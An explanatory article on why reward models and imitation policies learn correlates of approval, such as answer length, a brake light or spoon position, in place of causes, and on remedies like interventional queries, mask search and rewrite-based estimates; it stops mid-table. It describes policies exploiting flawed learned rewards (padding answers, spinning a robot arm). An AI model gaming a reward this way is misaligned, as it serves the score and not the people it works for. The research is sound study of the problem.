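# Using interventional queries so that reward models learn causes of approval rather than correlates

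## What separates a cause of approval from a correlate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Engineers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a rule for it, such as a helpful answer or a robot arm that moves considerately around a patient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its modern form to 2017, when researchers trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short stretches of play. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also train against the checker, and human preferences mainly influence style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

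The method depends on a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score behaviour or text. A reward model can predict people's choices very well and still score the wrong thing. If people prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers happen to be long, a model that scores length will give much the same scores as one that scores accuracy. Telling them apart requires changing an answer's length without changing its accuracy, or the reverse.

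### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to behaviour

The training data come from preference queries. A person sees two responses to the same prompt, or two trajectories (recorded sequences of a robot's states and actions), and picks the better one. The person gives no score and usually no reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) argues that this sparse, binary signal is a large part of why learned rewards often depend on features that merely occur alongside the preferred trajectories, and fail when that correlation disappears or reverses.

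To connect scores with choices, engineers assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

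Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the model scores the chosen answer three points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 3.05 when the chosen answer is three points behind. The formula has no term for why the person chose that answer, so using any feature that helps tell chosen answers from rejected ones lowers the loss.

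Engineers then train a policy, the system whose behaviour they want to improve, to score highly under the reward model. The usual objective is

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the policy as it stood before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and β sets the price of drifting. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

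π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A small mistake in the scores can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, especially when the penalty for drifting from the old probabilities is weak.

### A small causal graph

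A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. For preference data a small one is enough:

```
writer's knowledge  →  accuracy  →  hidden reward  →  label
writer's knowledge  →  length
```

The writer is whoever or whatever produced the answers, often a language model. The hidden reward is how much the person privately values an answer, and the label is the recorded choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) draws the same chain from prompt and responses through two unobservable rewards to the label. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), whose experiments concern robots, separates the features that influence the reward from nuisance features that do not. The nuisance features may still correlate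 with the others, because both have a common cause or because of how the data were collected. In the graph above, the common cause is knowledge, because a writer who knows more gets more right and also has more to say.

Misleading correlations can also come from the person judging the answers. A confounder is a variable that influences both what a person sees and how the person judges it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. The experts ask about niche topics, so they get long answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Expertise therefore affects both the prompt and the hidden reward. A reward model trained on this data will overrate technical answers for everyone else, because the technical answers in it were mostly judged by people who like them.

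A feature is causal if changing it, and nothing else, changes the person's judgement. A spurious feature predicts the judgement in the training data, but changing it alone does not change the judgement. In the graph, accuracy is causal and length is spurious, because no arrow leads from length to the hidden reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) graphs the trained reward model instead of the person. In that graph, the model's error appears as an arrow from non-causal factors, such as length and style, to the predicted reward.

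Everything else must be held fixed because features often change together. Adding a relevant fact makes an answer both longer and more informative, so a rater who likes the result may not care about length. Padding changes little besides length, so it is a better test of whether length affects approval. A feature can also be causal without mattering in every task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing, so the same cut could please a rater in one task and annoy the same rater in the other.

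Lamparth and colleagues use a related statistical definition, in which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't vary with it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Analysts can apply this test without altering any text, but they need a complete list of features. If the list omits accuracy, length will look relevant. Lamparth and colleagues describe their definition as a conservative proxy, since preference data alone do not fully identify which features are causal.

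### Observing a feature and setting it

P(label | feature) is the probability of a label among cases in which a feature happened to take some value. P(label | do(feature)) is the probability of the label when somebody sets the feature to that value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The reading on a working barometer is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure.

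Forcing the needle is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines the term as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. In the graph, an intervention erases every arrow that points into the variable. A randomised drug trial aims to do this by letting a coin flip, rather than education or health insurance, decide who takes the drug. In the graph of accuracy and length, an editor intervenes on length by padding or trimming an answer regardless of what its writer knew. Length then carries no information about the writer's knowledge, so any remaining link between length and the label is length's own effect.

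### One hundred comparisons

Suppose a rater judges only accuracy. In each of 100 comparisons, the rater sees an accurate answer and an inaccurate one, and picks the accurate one. The accurate answer is also longer in 90 of the comparisons.

A reward model that scores length alone now predicts 90 of the 100 labels. If it uses only which answer is longer, its best fit scores the longer answer ln 9, or about 2.2, points higher, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. Its average loss is 0.33, less than half that of a coin flip. It would do about as well on new comparisons from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal a problem.

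A model that scored accuracy perfectly would predict all 100 labels correctly, but training may still produce one that relies on length, because length is easy to measure from a text and accuracy is not. Suppose the model also has an imperfect signal of accuracy, correct in 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The loss is then lowest with a weight of 2.2 on length and 1.4 (ln 4) on the accuracy signal. When the two conflict, the model gives the longer answer a 69% chance of being preferred. It still predicts 90 of the 100 labels correctly. Kaddour and colleagues regard this sort of reliance as expected, because a model that ignored a useful association, when nothing in its training discouraged using it, would be wasting information.

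The length-only model does damage when a policy is trained against it. Suppose an answer has a plain version and a padded version with the same content, and when the starting policy produces one of the two, it produces the padded one 10% of the time. The length-only model scores the padded version 2.2 points higher. By the formula for the optimal policy, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the padded version by 9, so half of the outputs are padded. With β = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 81 and 90% of the outputs are padded, with no gain in accuracy in either case.

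Some of the early improvement in such a run can be real, because accuracy may also rise as long as the policy gets its extra length by favouring answers with more substance. But padding an answer is easier than adding knowledge to it. Lambert describes the resulting pattern, over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while actual quality peaks and then declines. In causal terms, the reward model's score was fitted to P(label | length) using observed lengths, so it is a poor guide for a policy that sets length directly.

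Correlations in real data are weaker than the 90% of the example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets, and found rates of 55.7% for human-judged answers to open questions, 59.6% for technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% for synthetic dialogues. Even on the open questions, where the correlation was weakest, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. The error can also work against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened correct answers to school mathematics questions while keeping them correct, and found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested. Several of the newer models scored the longer versions lower. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards verbosity,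 and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot.

The imaginary model, which scores answers only by length, predicts badly when the rater compares two equally accurate answers, one of them padded. The rater has no reason to prefer either, so over many such queries the choices split evenly, but the model gives the padded answer a 90% chance of winning. P(longer answer wins | it happened to be longer) was 0.9 in the original record, whereas P(longer answer wins | do(make it longer)) is 0.5. The model's average loss on these pairs is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both answers equally, so adding the pairs to the training data would reduce the weight on length.

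The query would be just as informative with an uneven split. If the padded answer had won 60 times in 100, length would be a weak cause of this rater's approval, adding about 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale rather than 2.2.

### Three remedies, and what "cause" means in them

Penalizing length is a simpler remedy, but it can shift the policy from one correlate of approval to another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a small language model, its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

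Three other remedies try to identify which features affect approval. An interventional query asks people to compare two options that a designer has built to differ in one chosen feature while the others stay fixed or vary at random. Counterfactual edits apply the same idea to the training data. Someone copies a trajectory, scene or text and changes one feature, trying to leave the rest as it was, so that the model can learn whether that feature should affect the score. The third remedy compares data from several environments, meaning sources or collection conditions between which the spurious correlations may differ, and keeps only the features whose link to approval holds across them.

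A cause of approval here means a cause of the person's judgement, which may not be something the person values. If raters see two answers with identical content and more often pick the one with the more confident tone, then confidence is a causal feature by the definition above. A reward model that learned the causes of approval perfectly would still reward confidence, even if the same raters later said that tone should have made no difference.

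## What happens when robots learn from correlates?

Robotics researchers encountered this kind of error in imitation learning, where a policy learns from recordings of an expert doing a task, without a reward model. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the sensor readings at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two hypothetical neural networks trained on the same driving recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human driver's braking accurately, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network learned to brake when the light was on. When that network drives, nobody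 else presses the brake pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for pedestrians.

The light is a good predictor because braking lasts for many frames of video. If the light is on now, the driver was braking a moment ago and probably still is. But the light is an effect of braking, and switching it on by hand would not make a human driver brake. It is therefore a spurious feature, as in reward modelling, except that the policy is predicting an expert's action instead of a rater's judgement. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, and its telltale sign is that extra information makes the policy worse.

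### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks to produce the symptom on purpose. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, the previous action was an extra number in the input. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies used the same architecture and demonstrations, but their input contained no usable trace of the previous action.

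All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that weren't given the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out expert moves better than the comparison policy but scored worse when it played.

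A driving experiment gave a similar result without any planted feature. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. They tested the policies in eight places absent from the training data. De Haan and colleagues reproduce one of that paper's comparisons, between a policy that saw the car's recent path and an identical network that did not.

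| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions. An intervention occurs when the game takes over because the car has been stuck for 30 seconds. The policy with history predicted the expert better but crashed almost twice as often. The spreads are wide, though, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the previous action. The car's recent path reveals how it was just steering, but including that path also gives the network more inputs to overfit.

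### Searching for the right mask

Statistics from the recordings alone could not distinguish the causes of the expert's actions from a mere correlate. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's current action, while the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, so the strength of association did not show which features were causes. A standard method of causal discovery tests whether a feature still carries information once the previous state and action are known. All three features looked irrelevant by that test, at under 0.03 bits each, because the car's previous state and action almost exactly determine its present state. De Haan and colleagues therefore turned to interventions.

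Suppose the input consists of n features. The expert might be using any subset of them, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Each corresponds to a mask G, a string of n ones and zeros that keeps some features and blanks out the others. The method has four steps.

1. Train one network to act under every mask. At each training step, draw a mask at random, set the excluded features to zero, and give the network both the masked input and the mask: π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. A single network then holds 2ⁿ policies.
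2. Run a mixture of these policies and record the states it reaches. Score each state by the disagreement among the policies, D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X)), and keep the states with the highest scores.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Find the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

Most frames of the driving recordings would be useless in step 3, because the brake light and the pedestrian call for the same action. A frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off is much more useful. Policies that respond only to the light would keep driving, while those that respond only to the pedestrian would brake, so one answer from the expert is evidence against a large share of the masks.

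Checking every mask in step 4 would be impractical, since 30 features give more than a billion masks. De Haan and colleagues assume that each feature contributes separately to a mask's score, so that p(G) ∝ exp(w · G) with one weight per feature. The algorithm samples masks, scores them and refits the weights by linear regression, then returns the most probable mask.

When no expert is available, the algorithm can use trial runs instead of queries. It picks a mask, runs its policy for an episode, and uses the total reward as the mask's score. This version needs a measurable reward, which engineers lack when they turn to human preferences.

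The natural comparison is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the policy acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, the policy retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the policy how to behave in the states that its own mistakes lead to, but it can take a lot of the expert's time. To reach rewards similar to those of the mask search, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The mask search needed far fewer, only 20 in total in one MountainCar test, because it uses the answers only to choose among policies that already exist.

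The search found the correct mask on both tasks. It took tens of episodes with trial runs, whereas generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until its trajectories resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. Expert queries didn't help on the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues attribute to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. Trial runs helped in all three games.

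Masking also works better when each feature represents a separate thing. A single pixel mixes many things, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. To test how much this separation matters, they scrambled the MountainCar input with a fixed rotation, so that each number blended causes with the previous action. This lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165, and the reward after 30 trial runs from −137 to −145.

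### Randomising the start

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, looked for a mask without querying an expert or measuring reward. They intervened by choosing the state in which a demonstration begins, which most robotics laboratories can already do.

Late in an episode, almost every variable correlates with every other because they share a history. At the first moment, the only common influence is whatever set up the episode, and drawing the starting state at random removes its influence on that state. For each observed feature, Pfrommer and colleagues then look for a variable of the starting state on which both the feature and the expert's actions over the next few steps statistically depend. If there is none, the feature can't be carrying information from the state to the expert, and the algorithm masks it.

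In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they added a square whose colour showed the previous action. The square's colour at the start was almost unrelated to the randomly drawn state, so the algorithm masked it, and the policy did nearly as well as one trained on images with the square painted over by hand. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the policy also improved a lot, but a gap remained, probably because the compressed features were still partly mixed.

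Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely never masks a cause, though it may leave a spurious feature unmasked. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert uses only observations that reflect the underlying state. That is reasonable for the control algorithm that served as the expert in these tests, but it would be a much stronger assumption about a person comparing two answers, who may respond to things irrelevant to the task.

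### Is the problem really causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. In the experiments that added the previous action to the policy's input, that input included everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden confounder. The expert's average action in an observed state was therefore the same as if somebody had placed the expert in that state. With unlimited data covering every combination of features, and a network able to represent the expert, cloning would have found the right policy. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data, limited models and feedback. A car that brakes by mistake receives "brake" as its previous action at the next step, so it brakes again and soon reaches situations that the expert never recorded.

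This loop can turn a small error rate into a large failure. If a policy errs with probability ε per step and the task has T steps, the number of extra mistakes from cloning can grow as T²ε, because one early mistake may cause mistakes at every later step. For DAgger the corresponding bound grows as Tε. Over 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in 1,000, cloning could fail at every step, while DAgger would make about one mistake. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did very well on several popular benchmarks, which they consider too easy to expose the problem.

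The disagreement is partly about the word "confounder". On either account, the brake light is a spurious feature, and a policy that relies on it fails for that reason. Spencer and colleagues add that sufficiently varied data should fix this when every relevant variable is visible. If a hidden variable affects both the recorded state and the recorded action, even unlimited data from the same source won't help.

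Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, study a hidden influence of this kind. In one example, a pilot tries to fly a small drone straight in a steady wind. The wind pushes the drone off course and also distorts the next recorded movement. A policy trained to copy the recordings may learn to move further left when the drone is already on the left, even though the pilot was trying to steer right.

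We can calculate the size of the error in a one-dimensional version. Let X be the drone's distance off course, U the push of the wind, and Y the recorded correction. Suppose the pilot corrects half of any deviation, so Y = −0.5X + U, and the wind accounts for a fifth of the variance of X. Ordinary regression then estimates the slope as −0.5 + Var(U)/Var(X), or −0.3, so the clone corrects too little no matter how many flights it learns from.

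Swamy and colleagues solve this with instrumental variables, a method from economics. The method needs a quantity Z that affects X but is unrelated to the current gust. The drone's earlier position qualifies if the gust began later. The ratio E[ZY]/E[ZX], with all variables measured from their averages, then gives −0.5, because the wind's contribution averages to zero. Their algorithm DoubIL extends the idea to neural networks. It clones the expert once, uses the clone and a simulator to generate new next states from the recorded earlier ones, and trains a second policy to predict the recorded actions from the new states. A companion algorithm, ResiduIL, doesn't need the simulator.

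Both algorithms beat cloning on three simulated control tasks with added noise, and on two of them they nearly matched the expert once they had enough data. The method works less well the longer the noise lasts, because the algorithm has to use an older state that the noise hasn't affected, and older states predict the current one less accurately. A large gap between the cloned and corrected policies is also a sign of hidden noise in a dataset.

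These explanations are compatible. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the drone's wind as a special case of a model that also allows for influences the expert can see and the learner cannot. A single set of recordings could contain both, along with the ordinary feedback that Spencer and colleagues describe.

### Do modern robot policies still do this?

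Many current robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) checked whether these policies copy their own previous actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on expert demonstrations and then on recordings of the policy. They then divided the network's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are, which is a sign of copying.

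Older policies, which predict an action directly by regression, scored above 1 on three simulated tasks. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, which means they made too little use of the past. To fix this, Torne and colleagues propose training the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones. This would seem counterproductive in the brake-light example, but it tripled the average success rate of diffusion policies with long histories.

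History may also be less harmful than the earlier work suggested. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with different architectures and amounts of data. With half the usual number of demonstrations, longer histories hurt performance on two of the three tasks that a policy can solve with a short history. The drop in performance shrank as they added data, and a better architecture reduced it further. This fits the account of Spencer and colleagues fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

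Irrelevant features of a scene still mislead modern robot policies. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each usually appeared with a particular background colour, and a diffusion policy learned to rely on the colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the data were rebalanced, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Another method, which looked for differences between successful and failed runs, attributed the failures to the stacked book, even though the robot should have used that book to choose its movement.

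Robots that take spoken or written instructions have a similar weakness. *CofactVLA* (2026) reports that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, often ignore the instruction and act on a prominent object or a familiar layout. Its remedy compares the model's processing with and without the instruction and suppresses what the images alone would produce. This raised a real robot's success rate in unfamiliar conditions by 52.3 percentage points. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites other work in which irrelevant objects misled robot policies, so the problem is not limited to one architecture.

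### From copying actions to learning rewards

A reward is supposed to describe the goal, so learning one might be safer than copying actions. Tien and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: Reacher, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a formula for the true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on the formula, made it act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. They then paired every trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and used the formula to pick the better one in each.

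They trained a reward model on these pairs and then trained a policy to score highly under it. For comparison, they trained another policy directly on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

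The policy trained on the reward model did badly because the reward model scored the wrong behaviour highly, not because the second stage of training failed to find high-scoring behaviour. In feeding, the reward model gave that policy 277 points and the much better policy 124.

The feeding error can be shown in one dimension. Let d be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth in centimeters, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so it contains a term like −|d|. In front of the face, where nearly all the recorded trajectories took place, d and −|d| are equal. With the spoon 30 cm in front, for example, both are −30. The reward model learned to reward d. If the spoon goes 20 cm past the mouth, −|d| is −20 but d is +20, so the model scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one in the mouth.

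The reward model used the spoon's position, which is a causal feature, but the score depended on it in the wrong way. Removing irrelevant inputs could not fix this, and it did not help in the feeding task.

In Reacher, irrelevant inputs did cause the problem. The speed of the arm's joints correlated slightly with the true reward in the recordings, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered for ordinary trajectories, but the policy could move the joints far faster than anything in the recordings, and it learned to fold the arm and spin. Performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed more of the irrelevant inputs.

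### Noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues also tested simulated raters with human-like flaws. One chose the better trajectory with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, which mislabeled under 3% of pairs. Others gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or flipped a tenth of the labels. In every case, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse. With the Bradley–Terry rater, more comparisons appeared to make the policies even worse, though the share of wrong labels barely changed.

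Performance fell most when the reward model lacked relevant features. In one feeding experiment, a reward model with all the relevant information led to success in 97.3% of runs. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy without that information still succeeded in 99.0% of runs when it trained on the true reward. It could learn to move carefully without seeing the food, as long as it was rewarded for getting food to the mouth.

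Sometimes the reward model received all the inputs it needed but didn't learn to combine them. Scratching an itch, for example, requires contact at the right place, a movement of some minimum length and limited force. More data and larger reward models didn't solve the task, but adding one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched properly greatly improved performance.

### Why accuracy gave no warning

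The usual accuracy test revealed none of these failures, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. In one of the noise experiments, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. The driving policies had shown the same mismatch, since those with better predictions had more collisions.

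Tien and colleagues found the reason by comparing learned and true rewards on two sets of behaviour, using a distance that ignores differences that wouldn't change which policy is best. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the trajectories used to train the reward models (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies reached during later training (0.707 against 0.598).

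Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but this did not help. They trained a classifier to distinguish state–action pairs in the original recordings from those that an earlier policy had reached while training on the learned reward. They used its output to estimate the divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward, trying weights from 0.01 to 10. The classifier was also a learned model, fixed before the new policy began training, so the policy could exploit the classifier's errors as well as those in the learned reward.

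This failure shows that a learned detector of unfamiliar behaviour can have the same weakness as a learned reward. We can infer little from it about the KL penalty in language-model training, which does not use such a classifier.

Tien and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model during training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled comparisons that included them, and briefly retrained both models. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They call this exploration preliminary, and retraining for longer in each round might have worked better.

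Misidentification wasn't universal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one when trained on 780 comparisons. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good one clearly higher. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs, so the reward model had little to get wrong.

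### Choosing more revealing comparisons

If the recordings contain a few trajectories that break the misleading correlation, it makes sense to ask about those first. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) developed a way to find them in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. "Offline" means the trajectories already exist and the learner can't request new ones. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, consists of six small grid worlds with planted correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, but the water also settles when an agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training, and this changes in the test.

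Their method, IMPEC, keeps a range of plausible reward models instead of one. At each step it selects the trajectory whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty among them, much as the mask search selects states on which policies disagree. It then places that trajectory in a ranked list by comparing it with a few others. If A beats B and B beats C, the method can add "A beats C" to the training data without another query, so each answer yields several labels.

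With the same number of queries, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, although all the methods did badly on one of them. In the lava task, where the agent must cross a gap in a row of lava, IMPEC's average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for the ordinary method, and the spread between runs was 1.97, compared with 12.83. The ordinary method's results varied more because it sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the spurious one.

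The statistical evidence is modest, since most comparisons used only five runs. Only one task gave a p-value below 0.05, and three others gave values between 0.08 and 0.10. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.082).

Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 labelled pairs to become as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, counting only the 150 pairs IMPEC started with. IMPEC also used 150 ranking queries, so ordinary preference learning needed five times as many questions in total. The labels contained little noise, and a wrong answer could do more harm in IMPEC than in ordinary training because IMPEC derives further labels from it.

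IMPEC can only choose among recorded trajectories. If no agent in the data ever stopped in the wrong place, ranking those trajectories cannot distinguish still water from reaching the goal, and a designer would have to build the missing comparison.

### Simulated raters and planted features

Tien and colleagues generated labels with a formula instead of human raters, which let them draw some conclusions that human data would not support. Because they had the true reward, they could tell when a policy was bad, and they knew the task was learnable because another policy had learned it. They could also add noise or hide a feature without changing anything else. If people had supplied the labels, the same failures might have come from inattentive raters or from disagreement about what good feeding looks like.

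The formula's approval also matches the true reward apart from noise, so these experiments can't reveal cases where people approve of something for a bad reason. The simulated raters were careless or short-sighted, but none of them preferred fast-moving joints or still water. The reward models received features directly as numbers, such as joint angles and distances, whereas a model that learns from video would first have to work out what the features are.

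A different limitation of planted features is that they don't show how often ordinary data contain such convenient shortcuts. When de Haan and colleagues print the previous action on a Pong screen, they know which feature is spurious and can remove it to measure the harm. The signed-distance error in feeding is more informative about ordinary data because nobody planted it. The trajectories were generated in an ordinary way, and an arm that starts in front of a patient rarely ends up behind the patient's head. Recordings from a real feeding robot would probably also contain few examples of the arm in that position.

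## Which features do language-model reward models respond to?

Tien and colleagues could remove a single input, such as joint speed, from their robot reward models and see what changed. A reward model for text receives only words, so it has no separate inputs for length, accuracy or tone. Researchers can instead edit an answer and score it again. If the edit changes only one feature, the difference between the two scores is that feature's effect on the score.

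This kind of experiment tests the trained model rather than the people whose judgements trained it, so it doesn't need human raters, but it also can't show whether people would react to the edit in the same way.

### Why average scores mislead

Comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers, without editing them, can give a wrong estimate of how length affects a reward model's scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method. Suppose a reward model gives two points for accuracy and ignores length. If 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are accurate, the long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.8. The naive method then gives a length effect of 0.8 points, although padding an answer would not change its score. The method can also miss a real bias. If the model deducted 0.8 points from every long answer, the two averages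 would be equal. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't correct either error.

Regression can correct for accuracy if someone has measured it. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's "linear reliance" as the weights that best predict its scores from a list of features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Like their test for spurious features, this requires a complete list of features. The weights also depend on the data, so answers from a newly trained policy may give different weights for the same reward model.

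Reber and colleagues instead want the average treatment effect:

ATE = average of R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)).

Here R is the reward model's score for prompt x, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of one answer that differ only in the chosen attribute, such as length. Usually only one version exists, so someone has to write the other.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, but it made other changes too. When it shortened film reviews, it deleted stray HTML tags. It also tended to tidy the formatting and write a little more formally than the original author. If the reward model gives tidy text higher scores, comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of tidiness with the effect of length.

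Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result. The two rewrites differ in length, but both have GPT-4o's habits, so those habits should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. For a long answer, the order is reversed. If Re(y, 1) is a longer rewrite of answer y and Re(y, 0) a shorter one, the estimate for a single answer is

- short original: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
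- long original: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

Both lines subtract the score of a short rewrite from the score of a long one. The average of this difference over all the answers is the RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) estimate. Averaging over only the short originals or only the long ones gives the effect for that group, and the two effects can differ.

One answer was a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The reward model ArmoRM gave the original 0.134, a longer rewrite 0.174 and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length added 0.040. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which gives 0.010, so most of the apparent gain came from other changes.

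Reber and colleagues print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from an online forum. Four were originally short and four long. Their averages are:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.1089 | 0.1380 (long) | 0.1339 (short) |
| Four long answers | 0.1230 | 0.1145 (short) | 0.1144 (long) |

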